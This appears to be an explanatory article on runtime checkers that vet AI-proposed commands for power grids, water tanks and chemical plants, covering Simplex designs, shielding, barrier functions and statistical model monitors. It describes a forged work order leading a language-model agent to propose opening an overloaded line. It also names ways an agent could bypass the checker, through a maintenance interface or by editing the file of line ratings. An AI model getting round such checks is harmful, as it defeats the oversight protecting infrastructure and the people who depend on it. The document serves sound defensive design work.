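# Checking an AI system's actions before they reach safety-critical infrastructure

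## What happens between an AI system's proposal and its execution

Runtime checking lets operators use an AI system in a power grid, a water network or a chemical plant without relying on it to be right every time. The AI system proposes a command, such as a new output for a generator. Just before the command takes effect, a separate program tests it against written safety conditions. If the command fails the test, or the test does not finish in time, the program alters the command or hands control to a simpler controller that engineers already trust.

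Run time assurance does not depend on machine learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on the method, says the controller being checked can also be a human operator. AI has made the method more attractive because learned controllers are often too complex to prove safe, whereas a checker can deal only with safety and ignore performance.

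The *AI component* is the learned controller or language-model agent that proposes actions, and nobody has proved it safe. The *plant* is the physical system being controlled, such as a grid or a cooling system. A *proposed action* is a command that the AI component suggests for the plant. The *safety specification* is the written, machine-checkable set of conditions that the plant and its commands must satisfy. The *checker* tests each proposed action against that specification. The *fallback controller* is the simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the checker rejects an action or reaches no verdict in time. Names vary between fields. Hobbs and colleagues use the terms "primary controller" and "run time assurance mechanism", while Slagel, White and colleagues call the two controllers "advanced" and "reversionary" in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous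 UAS*, a NASA paper on drones.

### From measurement to actuator

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes the full sequence for a language-model agent in a grid control room. It starts with an estimate of the grid's current state: which lines are in service, how much power each location draws, and what each generator produces. The agent receives an operator's request with supporting text, such as tickets, alarm notes and procedures. It then proposes one action from a fixed list: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some load, or do nothing. The agent has no credentials for the actuators, the devices that physically carry out commands, so it can only request an action.

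The checker first tests the form of the request. Does the generator exist, and is the number in range? It then applies the command to a read-only copy of the grid's state and solves a power flow, the equations that give the flow on every line from what generators feed in and customers take out. It releases action *a* in state *x* only if

*a* is well formed, and *f̂*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*,

where *f̂*(*x*, *a*) is the predicted state after the action and *S* is the set of states that meet the specification. When the checker refuses, the grid receives no command, and a human operator or a separately certified controller receives the case along with a list of the limits that the action would have broken.

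The prediction matters because a well-formed command can still do damage. In Rafy's example, a tampered work order tells the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. Every field in the command is valid, but executing it may cut off part of the network or overload another line. Rafy tested the design on a standard 14-node network, using randomly generated proposals in place of a language model's. The paper therefore provides good evidence of how the parts fit together, but little evidence of what real agents propose.

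A checker can also change an unsafe command instead of refusing it. Suppose a line with a rating of 100 MW carries 90 MW, and each extra megawatt from a nearby generator adds half a megawatt to it. If the AI component proposes raising the generator's output by 40 MW, the predicted flow is 110 MW, so a checker like Rafy's blocks the command. A *safety filter*, which is a checker that changes an unsafe action as little as possible, would instead pass an increase of 20 MW, the most that keeps the line within its rating. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as keeping the actual input that reaches the plant, *u*<sub>act</sub>, as close as safety permits to the AI component's desired input, *u*<sub>des</sub>.

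Sometimes no small change can make the proposed action safe, and the fallback controller has to replace it. Blocking the action without replacing it works only if the plant can safely be left alone. An overloaded power line keeps heating up if no action is taken, so Rafy's checker tests even "do nothing" against the current state of the grid.

*From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design for faulty industrial plants in which a simulator tests each set of actions the AI agents propose. If a set fails, the agents try again. If they don't find a safe plan within the latency budget, the plant's safety system takes over. *Latency* here means the time from measuring the plant's state to having a verdict on the proposed action, so it includes the AI component's deliberation and every retry.

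The *protection system*, the layer below all of this, is separate equipment, such as a relay or an emergency shutdown system, that acts on dangerous plant states whatever the controller does. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a simulated chemical plant with eight ordinary control loops and 11 independent safety functions. Their language-model agents work above the control loops and cannot bypass the safety functions. A bad command that the checker misses may therefore end in a shutdown rather than an explosion, but shutdowns are expensive, and avoiding them is a large part of a checker's purpose. A checker can also fail by rejecting an action that would have prevented a shutdown.

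### What a specification contains

Line loading is a typical limit on the plant's state. The flow *f* on a line must stay within the line's rating *F*, so |*f*| ≤ *F*. To test a proposed action against this limit, the checker needs a model that predicts the flow after the action.

A generator's ramp limit is a condition on the action itself. A large steam unit cannot change its output at will. If it can move by at most *r* megawatts per minute, a command to go from *P* to *P*′ within *t* minutes must satisfy |*P*′ − *P*| ≤ *rt*. With *r* = 5, a request for 40 MW more in four minutes fails, since the unit can manage only 20. This test needs no model of the network, just the present output and some arithmetic. (Rafy's prototype checks generator output limits but not ramps.)

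Other rules concern the order of actions, such as opening the cooling-water valve before the steam valve. To apply this rule, the checker must keep a record of earlier events, because a command to open the steam valve is correct only if the cooling-water valve has already been opened. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) explains why such rules need three verdicts. A monitor has only the events so far, which may show that the rule holds, show that it has failed, or leave the matter undecided. For the valve rule, the checker tests whether the proposed command would change the verdict from "undecided" to "failed". A rule that the steam valve must eventually close is much less useful, because no finite record of events can show that it has been broken, so engineers would have to add a deadline.

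Some checks don't rely on prediction. Vyas and Mercangöz compare simulation with "admissibility" tests, which check whether the evidence supports an action, whether the agent has authority to take it and whether it follows operating procedures. They also try a second language model as a judge. Any checker can enforce only the conditions that someone has written down, and only in as much detail as its model contains. A check's *coverage* is how much it takes into account. Later sections discuss the trade-off between coverage and checking time.

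### How this differs from other safeguards

Verification beforehand tries to cover everything a system could do. In model checking, for instance, a program searches a model of the system to establish that a property holds on every possible execution. A runtime checker examines only the execution under way, so it can work with an AI component whose internals are unknown. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the checker does not become harder as the AI component grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the work when the AI component is updated.

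The checker and the fallback controller still need offline proofs. Slagel and colleagues proved safety properties for drones while treating the main controller as a black box. In one case, they assumed only that the drone's speed stays within known bounds. They also showed how often the monitor must sample the drone's state for the proof to hold.

Penalising unsafe actions in training makes the AI component less likely to propose them, but it doesn't stop an unsafe action that the component has already proposed. Training penalties and runtime checks combine well, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a runtime check should not replace all confidence in the controller it checks.

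Human approval also comes before execution, and an operator can judge whether a command's aim is legitimate, which a physical check cannot do. But people need time, and Rafy notes that repeated suggestions from a machine can lead to automation bias, the habit of accepting them without much scrutiny. A later audit has no deadline and can examine far more, but it takes place after the command has been executed. Rafy's checker keeps a log for such audits, and each record contains a digest of the previous one so that later tampering can be detected. The log helps investigators reconstruct an incident but plays no part in the decision to release a command.

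### Three requirements from 1972

The classic account of what makes such a checker trustworthy comes from computer security. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the Air Force, proposed guarding against malicious users with a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it.

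1. Every action must pass through the monitor.
2. The programs under check must have no means of altering it.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

Anderson used a Honeywell system of the day to show how designs fail. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted this restriction for most of the operating system, even when it was acting for a user. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would make the monitor 200,000–300,000 instructions long, far too large to analyse. In the second volume, Anderson equates "small enough" with being capable of proof.

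All of this applies fairly directly to infrastructure. If an agent can also reach a valve through a maintenance interface, some of its actions can bypass the checker. If it can edit the file of line ratings, it can get an overload approved without tampering with the checker itself, for example by changing a limit from 100 MW to 120 MW. A language model acting as judge is too large for anyone to verify, however accurate it is.

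Recent designs mainly emphasize that no action should be able to bypass the check. For agents that manage computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a "non-bypassable" gate in front of every tool call that changes something. One experiment suggests that this requirement can matter less in ordinary use than one might expect. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), language-model agents set power caps on a distribution grid with many small energy resources. Consulting a checker was optional in one mode, while in the other the grid executed only commands the checker had approved. When consultation was optional, Claude Haiku used the checker in 93% of episodes and Claude Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory did not detectably reduce violations (p = 0.73 and p = 0.25).

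That result covers only two models on one task, and it doesn't justify making the check optional, because Anderson's requirement exists for agents that don't cooperate. The experiment does show that a compulsory check still passes its own mistakes along.

Those mistakes are a bigger problem for a plant than for a computer. Anderson's monitor looks up a permission in a table, while a checker on a grid has to predict physical effects from measurements. Rafy's proof that no released command breaks the specification assumes that every request goes through the checker, that actuators obey only released commands, and that the model predicts the relevant quantities exactly. Anderson's list has no counterpart to the last assumption. Rafy therefore says one has to trust the state estimate, the network model and the table of limits as well as the checker's code. Keeping the code small may be easier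 than getting the other three right.

### How much time there is

Infrastructure control has layers that run at very different speeds, and a check has to be fast enough for the layer where the AI component acts. The figures below are typical of power grids.

| Layer | Time scale | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Milliseconds or less | Disconnect faulty equipment |
| Primary frequency control | Under 30 seconds | Generators react automatically to a change in frequency |
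| Secondary frequency control | 30 seconds to 15 minutes | A central controller adjusts generator outputs to restore the frequency |
| Dispatch and tertiary control | Minutes to half an hour | Operators and scheduling software reassign production |

Relays act within microseconds to milliseconds, according to Energy Central, a trade site. Secondary control or operator action is slower and can take even longer after a serious disturbance, often tens of minutes, according to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012).

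A two-second check is too slow to be useful at relay speed, a heavy burden in primary frequency control and barely noticeable in dispatch. A language-model agent that needs several seconds to write its proposal belongs in the slower layers even without a check. Those layers allow time for a fairly detailed prediction, and the relays keep operating without waiting for the result of the check.

### Where AI components command and where they advise

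In grid control rooms, the documented role of AI is mostly to advise. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, writes in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine-learning systems can assist its staff with real-time insights and recommendations. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US energy laboratory, is developing a language-model assistant called eGridGPT. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes an architecture for it that joins a digital twin (a running simulation of the grid) to "recommendation governance", and lists full automation of the twin and its coordination with eGridGPT as the next step. Choi's slides from the same laboratory, *Control Room of the Future*, also describe guidance for operators, but include the automation of repetitive tasks.

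Research systems have gone further. Rafy lists five language-model systems for grid work and classes four of them as executing actions, on tasks such as optimising dispatch or clearing limit violations. The fifth, ChatGrid, only answers questions and draws displays. In three of the four that act, Rafy found no explicit check on a command's physical consequences before its release. The other relied on a sandbox run by a language model. Vyas and Mercangöz's agents also issue commands, but to a simulated plant.

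In the evidence from 2025 and 2026, AI systems advise operators in working control rooms and issue commands in research prototypes. This does not rule out a learned controller commanding a grid somewhere. While an AI component only advises, the operator who reads its recommendation acts as the checker. The case for an automatic checker gets stronger as the operator has less time for each decision or is no longer involved.

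### A tank as a worked example

A water tank is simple enough to calculate by hand but has the features that matter. An AI component proposes settings for its valves and pumps. The safety specification contains a single state limit, which requires the water level to stay below 10 m.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Level limit | 10 m |
| Fastest possible rise | 0.02 m/s |
| Time between measurements | 10 s |
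| Duration of one check | 2 s |
| Delay before the fallback pump takes effect | 30 s |
| Pump's effect after that | Removes more than the largest inflow |

The fallback controller's only action is to start the pump. When the water is rising at its fastest, it climbs another 0.6 m before the pump takes effect. A tank at 9.9 m meets its specification but may go on to violate it even if the pump starts immediately, so the checker has to step in while the level still looks safe.

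## Proofs that a rejected action can be replaced in time

A plant state is *recoverable* if the fallback controller can take over in that state and keep the plant within every safety limit from then on. The tank at 9.9 m is within its limit but not recoverable. A checker that tests only whether the next state meets the specification can therefore accept an action that leaves the fallback controller too little time. Engineers can prove that a checker won't accept such an action if it tests whether the next state is recoverable.

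### The induction

The proof uses the *reachable set*, which contains all the states the plant could enter within a given time under the assumed disturbances. When the AI component proposes an action, the checker accepts it only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Every state the plant could pass through before the next verdict meets the safety specification.
2. Every state the plant could be in when the next verdict arrives is recoverable.

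If either condition fails, the fallback controller takes over at once.

Assume that the plant is in a recoverable state when a verdict arrives. If the checker accepts the action, condition 1 keeps the plant within its limits until the next verdict, and condition 2 ensures that its state is recoverable then. If the checker rejects the action, the fallback controller takes over from a state that is recoverable by assumption. So a plant that starts in a recoverable state never breaks a limit. Yang, Islam and colleagues sketch the proof in this form in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*.

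The proof assumes nothing about how the AI component chooses its actions, so it holds even if someone has tricked the agent with a forged work order. For *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues need to know only which commands the unverified controller can output.

The definition of a recoverable state has no time limit. Yang and colleagues explain that engineers generally cannot say in advance how long the fallback controller will need to overcome the plant's momentum, so a guarantee covering only the next minute might expire just before the plant becomes unsafe.

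### The tank's threshold

Each check on the tank starts with a measurement and gives a verdict 2 seconds later. If the checker accepts the action, the next measurement comes 10 seconds after the first, and the next verdict comes at 12 seconds. If that verdict is a rejection, the fallback controller starts the pump, which takes effect at 42 seconds. By then, the water may have risen 0.84 m, at 0.02 m/s. The checker can therefore accept an action that may keep the level rising only if the measured level is below 10 − 0.84 = 9.16 m.

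The induction gives the same number. With the pump off, the tank is recoverable while the water is below 9.4 m, since the water can rise 0.6 m before the pump works. Water measured below 9.16 m will still be below 9.4 m when the next verdict arrives 12 seconds later.

At 9.3 m the checker must reject an order to keep filling, but it can accept an order to close the inlet because that stops the rise. If the valve closes as soon as the checker's decision arrives, the level gets no higher than 9.34 m.

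More generally, if measurements are *T* seconds apart, a check takes *c* seconds and the fallback controller needs *d* seconds to have an effect, the threshold is

10 − 0.02 × (*T* + *c* + *d*) metres.

Each extra second of checking reduces the usable height of the tank by 2 cm. Yang and colleagues let the calculation take up to a full decision period, but they don't count that time in their proof sketch. Leaving out *c* here would put the threshold at 9.20 m, and a tank measured at 9.19 m could then reach 10.03 m. Desai and colleagues look two decision periods ahead, so that the fallback controller runs at least once before the plant can leave the safe region. With a 10-second period, their rule would put the tank's threshold at 9.0 m. The rule is simpler to apply because it covers every command the AI component might send, but for the same reason it cannot make an exception for an order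 to close the inlet.

### Five assumptions

The proof assumes a correct plant model, a valid bound on disturbances, accurate sensors, verdicts that arrive on time and a working fallback controller. The table shows how high the water could get if each assumption failed by itself, starting from a measured water level just under 9.16 m.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
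| Plant model | Above 9.5 m the tank has half the cross-section, so the level rises twice as fast | 10.50 m |
| Disturbance bound | The water rises at 0.025 m/s instead of 0.02 | 10.21 m |
| Sensor accuracy | The gauge reads 0.1 m too low | 10.10 m |
| Timing | The next verdict comes 10 s late, and filling continues meanwhile | 10.20 m |
| Working fallback | The pump does not start | Rises until the tank overflows |

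Engineers can guard against some of these failures by lowering the threshold by the largest possible gauge error and having the system treat a missing verdict as a rejection. But no threshold helps if the pump is broken, so Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware and note that their method is not meant to tolerate hardware failures. Desai and colleagues assume that the state estimates are accurate within known bounds, and their drone case study leaves out wind.

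A single proof may not be feasible for a large plant. Desai and colleagues prove that separately checked modules can be combined if no two control the same output and each module's proof holds whatever the others do. This would suit two tanks with separate inlets, but it suits a power grid much less well because the flow on a single line depends on many generators. If each generator's proof must allow for the worst the others could do, there may be no acceptable action left.

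### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design built on this argument is Simplex, which was developed to let engineers install new control software while a plant is running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* on a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. The old controller stays available while the new one runs, so an error in the upgrade need not cause an accident. Much the same reasoning applies when the new software is an AI component.

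Lui Sha, one of the designers, generalized the idea in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) write in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* that the rule for switching between the two must keep the plant out of unsafe states and should use the complex controller as much as possible. The first requirement is trivial to meet on its own, by always choosing the fallback controller.

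To write the rule, engineers have to find the recoverable states. The earliest method, according to Yang and colleagues, worked for linear plants with a linear fallback controller. It uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases while the fallback controller is running. The method is quick to compute, but it doesn't cover the many plants that aren't linear.

Reachable sets work for a much wider range of plants. A program can in principle check whether any trajectory under the fallback controller breaks a limit, but in practice it has to overestimate the set of reachable states to avoid missing any. The overestimate tends to grow the further ahead the program calculates. Since recoverability covers all future time, the calculation may never reach an answer. If it does, it may label many recoverable states as unrecoverable, which causes needless switches to the fallback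 controller. The amount of computation also tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Yang and colleagues therefore compute reachable sets only for the short interval before the next verdict, and find the recoverable states in advance with a *barrier certificate*. This is a function that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative at the start, and cannot increase while the fallback controller is in charge. A plant that starts where the function is zero or negative can then never become unsafe.

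For the tank, one can write such a function by hand. Let *h* be the level and *s* the number of seconds before the pump takes effect, with *s* = 30 while the pump is off. Take

*B*(*h*, *s*) = *h* + 0.02*s* − 10.

Once the fallback controller has started the pump, *h* rises by at most 0.02 m each second while 0.02*s* falls by exactly 0.02, so *B* cannot increase. After the pump takes effect, *s* stays at zero and *h* falls. *B* is zero or more whenever the level is at 10 m or above, so a tank that starts with *B* < 0 never reaches 10 m. With the pump off, *B* < 0 means *h* < 9.4, as before. *B* must include *s* as well as *h* because a tank at 9.7 m can still be kept below 10 m if the pump will take effect in ten seconds, but not if nobody has started it.

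For harder plants, Yang and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for a polynomial with suitable coefficients. Numerical problems can cause such programs to return a function that is not a valid certificate, so the logic solver Z3 is then used to search for a state that violates the certificate's conditions. If Z3 finds one, the engineers adjust the settings and run the optimisation again.

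### Storing a plan instead of proving a controller

Simplex depends on a fallback controller that has been proved safe, and many plants have no such controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement, so the fallback controller can be a neural network and can be wrong.

At each step, the AI component proposes a command, and the fallback controller computes a plan that starts with this command and then brings the plant to a safe state. The checker tests the whole plan. If the plan passes, the checker stores it and the plant carries out the proposed command. If the plan fails, or the test runs out of time, the plant carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

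Suppose the tank is at 9.10 m and the AI component proposes to keep filling. The fallback controller proposes the plan "fill until the next verdict, then start the pump and leave it on". The water could reach at most 9.94 m under this plan, so the checker stores the plan and lets filling continue. Ten seconds later the gauge shows 9.30 m. The AI component again proposes filling, but under a new plan of the same kind the water could reach 10.14 m. The checker rejects the new plan and follows the stored one, which starts the pump next. The water peaks at no more than 9.94 m, the maximum calculated in the earlier check.

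Mehmood and colleagues call a plan *permanently safe* if the plant stays within every limit while it carries out the plan and then repeats the last command forever, whatever disturbances occur. If the first stored plan is permanently safe and the checker replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, then by induction the stored plan is always permanently safe. The proof doesn't require either controller to be correct.

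A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy that theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. Under this theorem, the AI component keeps full control if its commands always leave some safe plan available, the fallback controller always finds such a plan, and the checker accepts every safe plan. A poor fallback controller therefore reduces performance but not safety. The third condition is hard to meet because a checker that overestimates the reachable set will reject some safe plans.

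*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, a shorter account by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, describes simulations in which up to 15 F-16 aircraft fly towards the centre of a circle. The fallback controller used neural networks that compress a large table of collision-avoidance advice, and the compression makes some of that advice unsafe. With the checker in place, the aircraft kept the required separation of 1,500 feet.

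The checker must now predict the outcome of a whole plan at every step, which makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely. A more important limitation for infrastructure is that the plan must leave the system permanently safe. A car can stop at the roadside and stay there, and the tank's pump can stay on if the tank's only limit is at the top. A power grid has no obvious final command that stays safe forever, because demand keeps changing after the plan has ended. A plan for a grid would have to end by handing over to a controller that engineers already trust, and that controller would need its own proof of safety.

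### Shielding

Both versions of Simplex need someone to supply a fallback, either a controller or a plan. A method called shielding computes one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) treats safety as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller picks an action, the environment responds with any disturbance the model allows, and the controller loses if the plant ever breaks the specification. If the model has finitely many states, a program can solve this game before the plant starts running.

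A much simplified example is a tank with whole-number levels that overflows at level 4. On each turn the controller chooses to fill or to pump. Filling raises the level by 0 or 1, and the controller cannot predict which. A pump that has just started needs one turn to warm up, during which the level also rises by 0 or 1. After that, the pump lowers the level by 1 each turn.

The program works backwards from the overflow. At level 3 with the pump off, both actions may lead to level 4, so this state is lost even though it meets the specification. At level 2 with the pump off, filling may lead to that lost state. Pumping leads at worst to level 3 with the pump already warm, and from there the level falls. Going through the states again adds no more lost ones, so the calculation ends with this list of permitted actions:

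| Level | Pump off | Pump warm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Fill or pump | Fill or pump |
| 2 | Pump only | Pump only |
| 3 | None (lost) | Pump only |

The resulting table is the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues use shields in two ways. In one, the learning system receives the list of permitted actions before it chooses. In the other, it chooses freely and the shield replaces a forbidden choice.

A state has at least one permitted action if and only if it is recoverable, meaning that some way of controlling the plant can keep it safe. Simplex uses a narrower definition, which requires that one particular fallback controller can save the plant. Because the game covers every possible way of controlling the plant, the shield forbids no more than safety requires within the finite model.

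The finite model is also the main weakness. A network with 30 open-or-closed switches has more than a billion configurations, even before counting flows and levels. Engineers can group similar states together, but they must then round every value toward the worse case for the controller. If the real tank can rise by 1.2 levels in a turn and the model allows only 1, the shield's guarantee does not apply to it.

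### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) concluded that a monitor that watches a single execution of a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules for which every violation happens at a definite point. "The level never reaches 10 m" is a safety property because a record of any violation shows when the level reached 10 m. "The refill eventually finishes" is not, because an unfinished refill could still finish later, just as an open steam valve could still close.

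Some other requirements also fall outside this class. A requirement that fewer than one day in a thousand end with an overflow applies to a collection of days, so no single day can violate it. A checker can help an operator meet such a target, but can't enforce it by judging one execution.

Schneider's monitor can always prevent a violation by halting the program, but in a physical plant, halting the AI component does not stop water from flowing into the tank. The property still has to be a safety property, and the checker also has to start from a recoverable state. In the shielding example, no monitor can prevent an overflow if the tank starts at level 3 with the pump off.

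Adding a deadline to a requirement that a task eventually finish makes it a safety property. For example, any violation of the rule "the tank reaches 5 m within an hour" occurs at a definite moment, so a monitor can in principle enforce the rule. But if the model allows the inflow to stop altogether, no controller can guarantee a refill, and no state is recoverable with respect to this rule.

Proofs done in advance can still establish that something eventually happens. Desai and colleagues require their fallback controller to eventually bring the robot from any safe state to a region where the AI component can have control again. The safety theorem doesn't use this requirement, which is there to keep the robot from staying with the slower controller forever.

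### When the model is wrong

All of these proofs are about a model of the plant, and equipment faults can make that model wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the plant behaves, so a Simplex design made for the healthy plant may no longer work. This is a serious objection because the same event, such as a storm or a stuck valve, makes it more likely both that the plant will need its fallback controller and that the controller's proof no longer applies.

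Mehmood and colleagues reply that ordinary control design also assumes an accurate model, so their assumption is not unusual. The comparison with other methods seems right, but it does not help an operator whose model has just become inaccurate.

One response is to assume larger disturbances from the start. If the designers allow for a rise of 0.03 m/s instead of 0.02, the tank's threshold drops from 9.16 m to 8.74 m. The proof then covers larger disturbances, but the tank loses 42 cm of usable capacity even on ordinary days. The assumed disturbance must also stay below the rate at which the pump can lower the level. If the pump can lower it by only 0.04 m/s, a disturbance bound of 0.05 m/s leaves no recoverable level.

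Another response is to test the model while the plant runs. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, starts from a model that engineers have already proved safe. It uses formal proof to derive the conditions that real measurements must satisfy for the safety proof to apply, so engineers do not have to guess which measurements matter. In the tank model, two level measurements taken 10 seconds apart can differ by at most 0.2 m. If they show a rise of 0.25 m, the plant's behavior does not fit the model, and the system switches to a fail-safe action.

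Whether the warning comes in time depends on how full the tank was. Suppose the real rate is 0.025 m/s, so the water rises about 1.05 m between the first measurement and the pump taking effect. If the first measurement was 8.0 m, the water reaches about 9.05 m. If it was 9.15 m, the warning comes just as quickly, but the water reaches 10.2 m. ModelPlex adds a look-ahead check that allows for a bounded deviation from the model, but this again means choosing a bound and giving up some capacity.

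Noise in the measurements can also hide small errors. If each gauge reading may be off by 0.03 m, two readings can differ by 0.26 m when the true rise was 0.2 m. A test that avoids false alarms must accept anything up to 0.26 m, so it may miss a true rise of 0.25 m every time. To catch these errors, a monitor has to combine many measurements.

### Monitors that collect evidence against the model

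Three papers from 2026 do this in a similar way. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and, after each measurement, multiplies it by a factor that depends on the result. It fixes the factor for each possible result before the measurement, and must choose these factors so that the score cannot grow on average if the model is right. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of the score *ever* reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. A monitor that raises an alarm at a score of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

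*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with an agent that moves along a line. According to the model, a step to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. If the payoff is 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip, the model allows an average payoff of at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the score should shrink. But a wind that the model leaves out has raised the true probability to 0.95, so the score tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

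Real monitors are not given information about the wind, so they have to learn which payoffs work. In a variant where the agent mostly moves left, a monitor given the true probabilities would need about 130 steps on average. One that learned from the agent's position needed about 350, and one that estimated the probabilities separately for every position needed about 2,100. A given monitor cannot detect some mismatches. For example, if the agent moves left and right equally often, the wind's effects cancel out for monitors that use only each outcome's probability under the model.

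Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 simulated cases. When the model was right, false alarms stayed below 5% in every case. When it was wrong, their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm. The monitor that learned every transition separately missed 21.5% of those runs.

With the tank measured every 10 seconds, a delay of 67 steps lasts 11 minutes and one of 350 steps lasts nearly an hour, while the water takes only 42 seconds to rise from 9.16 m to the limit. The comparison is inexact, because a large error in the inflow would show up sooner. Still, this kind of monitor looks suited to slow changes, such as a pump that gradually clogs, and poorly suited to a burst pipe.

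The other two papers test a safety certificate instead of the whole model. For a plant with random disturbances, a barrier certificate is a function that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not increase on average. If its value starts at 0.02, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%. A single increase does not show that the certificate is invalid, so the monitor has to check whether increases are too frequent or too large.

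*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) extends this to certificates for other goals, such as reaching a target. In its example, a robot starts 10 units from its target and moves 0.01 units per step, backwards with a probability of one quarter and forwards otherwise. The certificate relies on the robot getting 0.005 units closer per step on average, but it does not account for a hill between 7 and 3 units from the target. If the hill raises the chance of moving backwards to one half, the robot makes no progress there on average. The monitor cannot collect real evidence of this until the robot reaches the hill. Similarly, a certificate that fails only in rare conditions, such as when a grid is under extreme load, would look sound until those conditions occurred.

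Giacobbe and colleagues prove the bound on false alarms but give no such guarantee for missed alarms, and they treat the ability to detect violations as a matter for experiment. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not predict an accident. In one of their simulated systems, 47% of runs raised an alarm and none became unsafe.

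Their most practical test used a robot arm under a learned controller. They introduced faults, such as rotated commands and a constant push on the arm, and had the arm stop when the monitor raised an alarm. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs without the stop and in 19 with it. The lower figure came from a setting that reacts faster but gives a weaker guarantee. Their formula allows a false-alarm probability of about 27% for this setting, instead of 10%, though none of the fault-free runs raised an alarm. With the standard setting, 40 runs ended outside the workspace. In some of the failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

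Cao and colleagues reset the score at the start of each run, so their bound applies to one run at a time. An operator who reset the monitor daily at a 5% level could expect up to 18 false alarms a year. Spreading the 5% over the whole year would avoid this but make the monitor less sensitive on any given day.

An alarm is also a reason to doubt the fallback controller if engineers used the same model to prove it safe. The robot arm could cut its motion and lock its joints, a response that depends very little on the model. The tank has no response quite as simple. A reasonable one would be to start the pump immediately, whatever the level, and call an operator. If the inflow exceeds what the pump can remove, only a separate protection system that shuts the inlet can prevent an overflow.

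## Proofs that an unsafe action can be corrected by a small change

Switching to the fallback controller is a drastic response to a command that is only slightly too large. A safety filter can correct the command instead, but it needs a measure of how close the plant is to danger, because a yes-or-no test does not show how much to change the command.

*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes three ways to build a filter. Control barrier functions limit how fast the plant may approach danger, predictive filters search for a complete safe plan, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the largest set of states from which the plant can be kept safe.

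### Control barrier functions

The method starts with a function *h* of the plant's state that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The plant stays safe as long as *h* never drops below zero, so the filter limits how fast *h* may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

Here *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0, such as a constant times *h*. Far from danger, *h* may fall quickly. The allowed rate shrinks as *h* approaches zero, and at zero *h* must not fall at all.

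Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays inside a set if *h* does not decrease on the set's boundary. Some later methods did not allow *h* to decrease anywhere, a rule that would prevent anyone from ever adding water to a water tank.

The function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available command meets the condition. Given the AI component's command *u*<sub>des</sub>, the filter then solves this problem at each step:

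minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

For the plants that Ames and colleagues consider, d*h*/d*t* depends linearly on the command, so the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the condition keeps the plant in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the plant out, such a controller drives it back.

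The barrier certificates in the previous section apply to a plant under one fixed controller. A control barrier function leaves the choice of command open, so the filter can keep most of what the AI component proposed. Most of the applications Ames and colleagues list involve robots and vehicles, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the method to an F-16 jet.

### Trimming a valve command

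Suppose the tank has an inlet valve that responds at once, and let *h* be 10 m minus the water level. The controller acts every 10 seconds, and *h* may shrink by at most a tenth per step:

*h*<sub>next</sub> ≥ 0.9 *h*<sub>now</sub>.

(*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites a 2017 paper that used control barrier functions of this step-by-step kind for two-legged robots.)

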